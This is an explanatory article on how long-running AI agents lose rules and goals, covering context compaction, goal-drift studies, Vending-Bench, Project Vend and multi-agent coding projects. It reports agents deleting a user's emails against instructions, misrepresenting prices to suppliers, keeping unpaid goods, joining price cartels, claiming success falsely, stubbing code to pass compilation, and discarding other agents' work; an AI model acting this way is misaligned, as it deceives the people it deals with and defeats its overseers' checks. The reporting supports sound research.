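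The limit exists because a note of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms. If there are more possible histories than possible notes, at least two histories must share a note. Bob then has to give the same answer for both, even when the question is about something that differs between them.

The paper's example is an agent that records which outside packages a program uses. A user later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the exact set. If the program uses N of U possible packages, a summary that always allows a correct answer needs

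bits ≥ log₂(number of ways to choose N packages from U) ≥ N × log₂(U / N)

For 1,000 packages out of a million, the minimum is more than 10,000 bits, and a better model or prompt cannot get below it. A plain list that gives each package a 20-bit number takes only about twice the minimum.

The theorem covers one compaction, and later ones can only lose more information. It does not apply to information the agent can look up again, for example in a file that lists the packages. The theorem shows that a summariser must leave something out, but Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", is seven words long and would fit into any practical summary, so its loss was the summariser's failure.

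Real summaries also fall well short of the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it the summary would be used only to check whether an item was among them. Answers based on the summary were not much better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, which is a compact table designed for such checks, made far fewer errors at the same size. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the service, because it is unclear whether a language model could reliably read such a table.

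### Progress in files and progress in context

Agents lose progress as well as rules when their history is summarized, and how much they lose depends on where the progress is. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run at 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had one of twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent continued from that summary, with only as many steps as the successful run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

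In web research, almost all progress is in the context, as facts found and leads ruled out. In coding, much of it is in the program's files. For the coding tasks, the researchers also tested the agent without any history or summary, starting either from the original files or from the half-finished ones:

| Point of interruption | Research, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, half-finished files only | Coding, original files only |
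|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Later interruptions hurt the research agent's results but improved the coding agent's. When interrupted at 75%, the coding agent completed 71.9% of its tasks with only the half-finished files, and adding the summary raised that by another 14 points. At 25%, the summary made no clear difference. Starting again from the original files worked badly at 75% because few steps remained.

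These tests were severe because they kept only a tenth of the history and allowed the agent no extra steps to recover. They also gave the agent the original task instruction word for word after each compaction, so they measured lost progress rather than lost rules.

An agent can repeat work even when a summary records its progress. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, adapted OpenClaw's compaction method for tasks in simulated apps, where the agent could look up earlier information again. At 590 points of compaction, they compared how the agent continued with and without the summary. With the summary, its first action failed more often, by about one extra failure in every nine continuations, and it repeated more of its earlier actions. The agent could recover the facts, but it seemed to lose track of which steps it had already taken.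 The experiment used one model with context limits of only 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

### Remedies

One remedy is to store rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing rule into a separate register, which the scaffold added after the summary. The register kept 90% to 95% of the rules. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on questions with two possible answers. Chen had the scaffold "pin" each rule by reinserting its exact words after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. In a separate test with three of the models, agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of permitted actions.

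Pinning was less effective in the re-created inbox. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. This is probably because some summaries had changed the task to deleting promotional email, so the rule contradicted the plan in the summary. An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context, as happens in long business simulations.

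A system that keeps a register also has to recognise a rule, which is difficult when the user only implies it, and record when the rule ends. Yue's instruction applied until she gave her approval, but approval to delete one batch of emails would not have covered the next.

Rules in files similarly avoid the summary, and users can inspect them more easily. But someone has to put them there, and people naturally type a request about one inbox into the chat. VelvetShark notes that OpenClaw by default cuts off any standing file after 20,000 characters, so a rule near the end of a long file may never reach the model. OpenClaw's subagents receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, so they miss rules stored in MEMORY.md. Adding more memory doesn't always help, since some memory scaffolds lower agents' scores on long tasks.

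The file's place in the input matters too. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a standing part of the input that the scaffold did not change. When the rule was a memory entry inside the history, violations rose by 45 points, almost as much as for an instruction in chat.

A check in the scaffold's code works even if the model has lost the rule. VelvetShark, who stresses that prompts cannot enforce anything, recommends permission gates and restricted tools. Yue's agent could have had permission only to read email, or a delete tool that worked only on a list she had approved. The check must cover every route to the mailbox. The agent in the screenshot deleted emails through terminal commands, so a check on a separate delete tool would not have stopped it. Restricting the permissions of the agent's email login would be safer. Stopping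 an agent should not depend on the model either. A stop command that ends the agent loop in code would have let Yue stop the agent from her phone, without going to the Mac mini.

Code can check whether a user has approved a deletion or whether a file is in a forbidden folder, but it cannot easily check whether an agent has kept a design simple or discussed a change of approach before making it. Instructions like these, about how to work, were among those the summaries lost most often. Approval also takes up the user's attention, and someone who has to confirm hundreds of deletions may stop reading the requests.

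## Keeping to a goal in simulated trading, a shop and a football club

Summer Yue's email agent apparently lost its instruction when its context was summarized, and putting an instruction back usually gets an agent to follow it again. But agents can also stray from a goal that is repeated word for word in every input. Researchers have studied this in simulations where an agent runs an investment fund, a vending machine or a football club for months or years of simulated time, and Anthropic has had an agent run a real shop. The results show three kinds of failure, which need different fixes.

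| Failure | What the agent's record shows | What a scaffold can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the goal | The goal has dropped out of the input, or plays no part in the agent's reasoning | Store the goal outside the history and repeat it |
| Being talked out of the goal | The goal is in the input, but the agent follows requests, arguments or examples that point elsewhere | State which goal has priority, and keep misleading history out of the input |
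| Pursuing the goal badly | The agent names the right goal and takes actions that do not serve it | Supply better tools, checks and procedures |

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated fund called Apex Capital. The system prompt assigned a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the agent received new prices and a budget and could buy and sell stocks. Each stock offered either low emissions or high profit, never both, so the researchers could measure how closely the agent kept to its goal from its trades, without relying on its own account of them.

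The agent then came under pressure from stakeholders who complained by email and from news articles that praised more profitable rivals. Once it began to drift from its goal, other articles approved of the new direction. None of the messages contained an instruction to change the goal. The most effective messages appealed to the model's trained helpfulness, for instance by describing how higher returns would benefit pension funds.

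In a second test, the agent had to switch goals by itself. Its instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimise emissions. Profit was an instrumental goal, one that matters only as a step towards another. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool and notice when the first phase was over.

The main drift score compares the share of the budget that went into stocks matching the assigned goal with the same share in an undisturbed baseline run:

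drift through action = baseline share − test share (or zero, if the result is negative)

An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. A separate score for drift through inaction measures how much of the portfolio the agent left in stocks it should have sold after the switch. Because negative results count as zero, chance differences between runs can produce a small positive average, so low scores are weak evidence of drift.

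The study tested four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37 under pressure, and agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Reminding agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal", and ordering them to ignore the other goal, almost eliminated the drift. The agents may therefore have drifted partly because they read a vague instruction in a defensible way, since a human fund manager would also take some notice of angry stakeholders.

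Even with the reminder, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially in the switching test after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit, and in the hardest conditions it was only slightly slow to sell. The paper's headline result, nearly perfect adherence beyond 100,000 tokens, applies only to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs, although the correct goal was still in its input.

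Distance from the prompt explained little of this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they replaced the agent's own turns with random text, drift rose with the number of such turns. The agents seem to have continued the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. This would also explain why the reminder worked under plain pressure, when the agent only had to keep behaving correctly as it had from the start, and failed after a switch, when it had to stop buying oil stocks after doing so for 32 quarters.

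### Drift inherited from another model

If agents copy the behaviour in their history, it should matter which model produced that history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, in the same simulation but with models released in 2025. All the newer models showed practically no drift during 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions. The researchers then gave them a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue from it for ten more steps.

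Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often named the right goal without fully acting on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer history that included a switch between goals, only GPT-5.1 did so every time.

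Much of the remaining drift occurred because the models failed to undo earlier decisions. They invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, although their prompt told them to reallocate the entire budget. In one run, Qwen3-235B identified the current phase, listed two poor performers as candidates for sale and then kept them because it had received "no explicit sell orders".

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and left the rest of the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one immediately. Correcting the goal in a standing file may therefore not be enough to redirect a session with a long history of pursuing a different goal.

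These results have limits. The handover under pressure used only one GPT-4o mini history, with ten runs per model. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because the task is a simpler one that amounts to sorting a queue.

The findings still matter for any scaffold that changes models during a task, for example by using a cheaper model for routine steps and a stronger one for difficult ones. The stronger model may treat the transcript as a precedent and continue the mistakes in it. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring what agents inherit. It might be safer to start the new model with a fresh context containing the goal copied from its original source, the current state of the work, and an instruction to review existing commitments. The experiments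 did not test this, and a handover note from an agent that has drifted could present the drift as settled strategy. Anthropic's engineers had a similar worry when they withheld the builder's working record from the evaluator.

### Vending-Bench: a small business and some large collapses

An agent can also fail while keeping its goal and facing no pressure to change it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simple simulated business for a long time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business roles. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It finds wholesalers by web search, orders by email and sets prices, while a subagent stocks the machine and collects the cash. Demand depends on price, weather, season and day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the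 agent's cash and unsold goods at the end.

The scaffold gave the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, it also provided three kinds of external memory without size limits: a scratchpad for free text, a store of labelled entries and a database the model could search by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a summary on the scratchpad every day but never read one back.

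Sonnet had the best average over five runs, $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. One person who tried the task for five hours made $844. All the models had runs that went wrong, usually for the same trivial reason. The agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to stock the machine that morning, when it only had to wait for the goods to arrive later in the day.

Instead, the agents made up elaborate stories based on the error. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The scaffold kept sending a message to continue the mission, and the model kept answering that no business existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal destruction, on one second's notice, over goods that had arrived. An o3-mini agent began writing out the names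 of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

These agents still had the goal, because the scaffold repeated it, but they misunderstood their situation. Each new message added to a history that supported the misunderstanding. They rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email, worked out what had happened and started selling again.

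Backlund and Petersson checked whether the trouble began when the 30,000-token history filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the history filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. But the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its history filled. Without it, the correlation across the other eight is about 0.81. The logs are better evidence, because they show that many collapses began with a misread delivery. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents given more history also did worse than those given less.

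### Project Vend: a real shop gets procedures

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude a real shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this first phase of Project Vend, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by chat for about a month, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking their cost. When an employee questioned the discounts, the agent said it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

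The agent running the shop failed in two ways. Customers talked it out of making a profit through a series of polite requests, and it pursued profit badly because it did not look up its costs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports the same pattern at the company's other machines, where none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular human help, and they often put pleasing customers first.

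For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the team moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rebuilt much of the scaffold. The agent got new tools for keeping customer records and checking what each item in stock had cost, as well as better web research. A new procedure required it to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer. The team also added a second agent to sell custom merchandise and a supervising agent, named Seymour Cash, to set targets and rule on exceptions.

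Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic largely credited the procedures, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times. It was less clear that the supervisor helped. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits rose. It ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper, so it was probably swayed by the same appeals. Since the model, the tools and the procedures all changed, the project cannot show how much each contributed.

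Tougher customers soon exposed the remaining weakness. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put one agent in charge of a kiosk at the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. The agents began with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

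### Vending-Bench 2: from collapse to weak bargaining

Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to make the simulation harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may overcharge or deceive the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The scaffold has better tools for notes and reminders, and the prompt specifies that only the bank balance after one year counts. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because both the rules and the scaffold changed.

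In the September results, which appear in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance after one year, $15,515, while Claude Fable 5.1 ended with only $5,422. Two of the three newest models earned more than their predecessors:

| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
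| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline. They outperform other models mainly because they are better at finding and negotiating low prices. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best score, though no person has earned that much in the simulation.

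A generally stronger model does not always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. The model's reasoning showed that it recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for test questions. It also bargained weakly and ordered too little to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it this cautious, but the report does not establish that. An agent that knows it is being tested gives poor evidence of how it would run a real shop.

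Agents can also score highly by acting dishonestly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. When several agents competed at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Agents that lie for profit are still pursuing their goal, but by means that an honest employer would forbid, so a measure of goal-keeping alone would count their behaviour as a success.

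### A football club with four different scaffolds

The Vending-Bench test with GPT-4o mini kept the model fixed but varied only one part of the scaffold, the length of the history. Zang (2026), in *FromPitch2Board*, compared whole scaffolds in this way, using a simulated football club. An agent in the coach role picks the team and the tactics. A recruiter can also scout and buy players, and a full manager also sells players and looks after the budgets. The main score compares the club's league points with those of a simple scripted manager:

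score = (agent's average points − script's average points) / standard deviation of the script's points

One unit is worth roughly 13 league points in a season. The simplest scaffold was stateless, meaning that each decision was a fresh call containing only the current situation. Zang compared it with three scaffolds made for coding agents: Pi, which is deliberately minimal, Claude Code and Codex. Each ran with two DeepSeek models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro. In the full manager role, the gains over the stateless scaffold were as follows, with standard errors:

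| Scaffold | Gain with Flash | Gain with Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.40 ± 0.25 |
| Claude Code | 0.35 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.22 |
| Codex | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 0.38 ± 0.18 |

The gains are two to six points a season. The smallest could easily be due to chance, but all six are positive. Replacing Flash with Pro in the same scaffold changed the score by no more than 0.09 either way, so the choice of scaffold mattered more here than the choice between two related models. This comparison does not show how much a weak model and a strong one would differ. More expensive scaffolds did not always produce larger gains. With Pro, Pi cost about as much to run as the stateless scaffold, while Codex cost 13 times as much.

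Memory does not seem to explain the improvement. Zang ran Claude Code with Flash both with a session that continued from one decision to the next and with a new session each time. The coach's results were the same. The manager earned 3.56 fewer points with the continuous session (standard error 2.28), so the loss may be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Even without continuity, this set-up scored 1.08, compared with 0.67 for the stateless scaffold in the main experiment. The simulator gives the agent the squad, the table and the budget before every decision, so the agent needs to remember little, much as a coding agent can continue from half-finished files.

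GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem. In the stateless scaffold, it earned 46.1 points as coach and 58.1 as recruiter, but only 46.8 as full manager. With the wider role, the share of decisions it skipped rose from 1.1% to 57.9%. It skipped 58% of its matchday decisions, though it had almost never skipped them as a recruiter. Its goal was unchanged, nobody had argued against that goal, and there was no long history to distract the model. Adding responsibilities was enough to make it passive. None of its actions were invalid, so a scaffold that checks only for errors would have missed the problem.

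When Claude Code with Pro managed clubs for ten years, again without memory between decisions, it failed to maintain its squad, a fault that a one-season trial could not expose. Its average rose to 85.4 points in the third season and fell to 47.1 by the sixth, as the squad shrank from about 24 players to 12. Many players had left when their contracts ran out. The interface did not show the agent when contracts would end and gave it no way to renew them, so the decline was partly due to the software around the model. But the agent could see the shrinking squad before every match and still bought too few replacements.

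## Many coding agents on one project: a C compiler and a web browser

An agent working alone can read the state of its task from the project's files. When several agents edit those files at once, the state changes as they work, and two agents may fix the same bug or undo each other's changes. Two projects in early 2026 handled this in nearly opposite ways. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler with no agent in charge. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried a similarly flat team for a web browser. When that team failed, Cursor switched to a hierarchy.

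### Sixteen agents without a manager

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that his agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks without internet access. In nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The total cost was just under $20,000, or about $10 a session.

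The scaffold was a version of the Ralph loop in which each agent had its own endlessly repeating script. Every session used the same prompt, which told the agent to split the problem into small pieces, keep track of the current one, work out what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. Only one agent ended its loop, by accidentally killing every command shell on its machine, including the one running the script.

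Each agent had its own copy of the program and sent finished changes to a shared git repository. To claim a task, it added a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a folder called current_tasks. Git rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so if two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to fetch the latest version, where it found the other's file and picked a different task. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent its own and deleted its file from current_tasks. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could generally resolve the conflicts.

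The agents had no other way to communicate, and nothing in the scaffold managed the project's larger goals. Carlini let each agent choose its own task, and it usually took the next most obvious problem. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a file of failed approaches, and Carlini also asked for progress files in the prompt. He gave a few agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, criticising the design or maintaining the documentation.

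### Tests as a list of things to do

With no manager, the agents depended on tests to find out what still needed work. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents work to pass them even when they check for the wrong thing. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed a new kind of mistake. While many tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could work on a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile, such as the SQLite database.

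He also designed the tests around the models' weaknesses. The tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and saved the details in log files, with each error and its cause on one line so that a simple search would find them. Because the models cannot tell time, agents would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so the tests had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent reran its own fixed sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something, and the agents together covered much more of the suite.

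Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini then added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code.

### The Linux kernel

The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Earlier, the agents had hundreds of separate tests to work on, but compiling the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. The locks didn't help because there was no other task to claim, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

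Carlini solved this by changing the test. GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, already compiles the kernel correctly, and a program can combine files from two compilers. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could move some of those files to GCC and try again. With one faulty file among 1,000, ten rounds are enough to find it if each round rules out half of the remaining files.

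Each agent started with a different random share, so they found different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took further tests of combinations. The method needed a correct compiler to compare against, and most new software has no such reference.

### The finished compiler

The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. With the previous model, Opus 4.5, the project had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

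Carlini also reports the compiler's limits. On x86 processors, which most PCs use, Linux starts in a 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The code from Claude's compiler took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. The compiler also generates less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking code that had worked.

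Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, independently examined the code and wrote about it in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls it a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found nothing new in the design, which closely follows LLVM and GCC, and thought several choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem. He concluded that the compiler would not do well far beyond its test suite, and its list of reported bugs appeared to support this. Using tests to assign the work naturally leads to this problem, because the agents had little reason to improve anything the tests did not measure.

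### Cursor's team of equals

Cursor's browser began as a side project of Wilson Lin, who works at the company. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recounts that he first asked a single agent running on Opus 4.5 to plan a browser and repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but lost track of the project and often reported success when it was far from finished.

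Lin then gave all the agents the same role. They shared one file that listed what each was doing, and an agent had to lock this file before changing it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Agents held the lock too long or never released it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and others changed the file without taking the lock. More instructions in the prompt did not help.

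A single shared lock limits a team of any size. Suppose an agent working alone would hold the lock for a share f of the time it takes to finish a task. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so

greatest possible output of the team = 1 / f agents

If waiting for the lock was the only reason twenty agents produced only as much as two or three would, each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time. A hundred agents would then have produced no more than the twenty did.

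Lin next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file at any time, and the system rejected an agent's write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent was responsible for the whole browser, so the agents avoided the hard parts and made small, safe changes that would not cause conflicts. They worked for long periods without making progress.

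### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor assigned the tasks and was responsible for getting them done, and workers carried them out. At the end of each round, a judge decided whether another was needed, a role similar to the separate evaluator's in Anthropic's scaffold for a single builder. Workers no longer had to coordinate with each other, which removed much of the confusion. But every round had to wait for its slowest worker, and a plan made in advance could not account for what the workers discovered.

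To make the system more flexible, Lin merged the planner and the executor into one agent that ran continuously. He also removed the judge, because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The merged agent had to plan, do research, hand out tasks, review and merge code, and decide when the work was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself, refuse to create more than a few tasks, and declare the project complete too early. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar trouble as full manager of the simulated football club and skipped most of its decisions.

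The final design arranges the agents in a tree. A root planner is responsible for the entire request and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part further. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the program, without contacting other workers. It then sends the planner that requested the task a single report of what it did, what it found and any potential problems. The planner can then plan the next step, even if it had considered its part finished.

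This structure also keeps each agent's context small. A planner's context does not fill up with code, and a worker's contains little besides its own task. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suspects that keeping contexts small matters more than the parallel work.

Cursor had also used an integrator, a single agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. With hundreds of workers, it delayed the others much as the shared lock had, so Lin removed it. In his first account, Lin describes the judge as part of the working system, but in the follow-up he says he dropped it before reaching the final design.

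### The browser's code and its critics

The agents worked on the browser for about a week without human intervention and wrote over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. At its peak, the system ran several hundred agents and recorded about 1,000 commits an hour (a commit is a saved set of changes).

Programmers who looked at the published code objected that many versions did not compile, and pointed out that a browser supposedly built from scratch relied on existing libraries. Lin answered in the follow-up that Cursor had not meant the browser for outside use and had expected imperfections. The errors resulted partly from a deliberate choice. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it. Lin therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors,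 which he thought would require a clean-up before any release.

Lin blamed the agents' use of the libraries on his instructions, which had not made clear what they were allowed to use. Listing the forbidden libraries in a later run corrected the problem. He also blamed the original specification for an early design that could not grow into a full browser. These explanations are plausible, but they also mean that the hierarchy could not make up for a vague request. Instead, hundreds of agents quickly implemented the request's flaws. By July, Lin had written that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

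The number of commits is a poor measure of how much useful work such a system does. In the same July article, Lin compared the old scaffold with a redesigned one by having agents rebuild SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet, and they did not know about the test suite used to grade them. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, 7,771 of them in a single file that 1,173 different agents had edited. Its planners, working separately, had built three different SQL packages. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

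In the new scaffold, a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Planners record design decisions in shared documents, and the code contains references to them that the compiler checks. Workers can flag a file that has grown too large, and the scaffold then blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up. With four combinations of models, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. Cursor made all these changes together, so the comparison does not show which mattered most. The hierarchy had stopped agents from waiting for a lock, but it had not solved the coordination problem, because they still duplicated each other's work and ran into conflicts when merging it.

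### Why locks worked for the compiler and not for the browser

Carlini used 16 agents and Cursor used 20, so the number of agents does not explain the different results. One reason is that each lock in the compiler project covered a single task, while Cursor's lock covered the list of everyone's tasks. In the compiler project, an agent that found a task taken could immediately start another, so an agent could hold a lock for hours without harm. In Cursor's project, one agent that was slow or failed to release the lock could block the entire team.

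The two systems also enforced locks differently. In Carlini's, git would reject a conflicting claim to the shared repository, however the agent interpreted the locks. Cursor's lock depended on agents using it properly, and some wrote to the file without it.

Better enforcement was not enough, however. Cursor's agents still avoided the hard tasks under optimistic concurrency control, which works much like git's rule against out-of-date changes. Carlini's agents chose from a list of failing tests, and a difficult test stayed on the list until an agent fixed it. They also had a conventional design to work within. Lattner found that the first major commit set out a basic textbook architecture for the compiler, with detailed design documents. An agent could work on one stage of the compiler without first agreeing with the others where that stage began and ended. The same locks stopped being useful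 when the agents worked on compiling the kernel, which was one indivisible problem. This suggests that the independence of the tasks mattered most, although the two projects also used different models, and nobody tried each project's locks on the other.

Locks take effort to maintain even when tasks are independent. In a hobby project, kiankyars (2026) had six agents build a simple database similar to SQLite, using lock files like Carlini's. Of the 154 commits, 84 only claimed tasks, released them or cleared away old locks. The share of time spent on locks was probably smaller, because claiming a task is much quicker than writing a feature. But the overhead grows as tasks get smaller, because every task needs a claim and a release. Git also cannot detect whether a lock's owner has crashed, so an agent or a person has to remove abandoned locks.

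### The supervised rewrites of 2026

By the middle of 2026, engineers were using teams of agents to rewrite widely used programs. One was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and is part of Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that Bun kept having. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. The job took 11 days in May, with up to 64 agents at a time running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

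Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.

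About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other. They shared a working folder, and one ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Another ran a command that discards such changes. Giving each agent its own copy of the program would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the agents among four copies. He also had Claude add a ban on every git command except those that commit a specific file.

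The agents did not choose their own tasks, so they needed no task locks. When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the scaffold saved them to files, grouped them by component and divided them among the agents. The errors served the same purpose as the failing tests in Carlini's project.

Some agents then got components to compile by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, and they wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours without him correcting the code by hand. Instructions were not enough to manage Bun's tests, some of which use enough memory or start enough processes to crash a computer, so Sumner had the operating system limit what each test could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several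 times.

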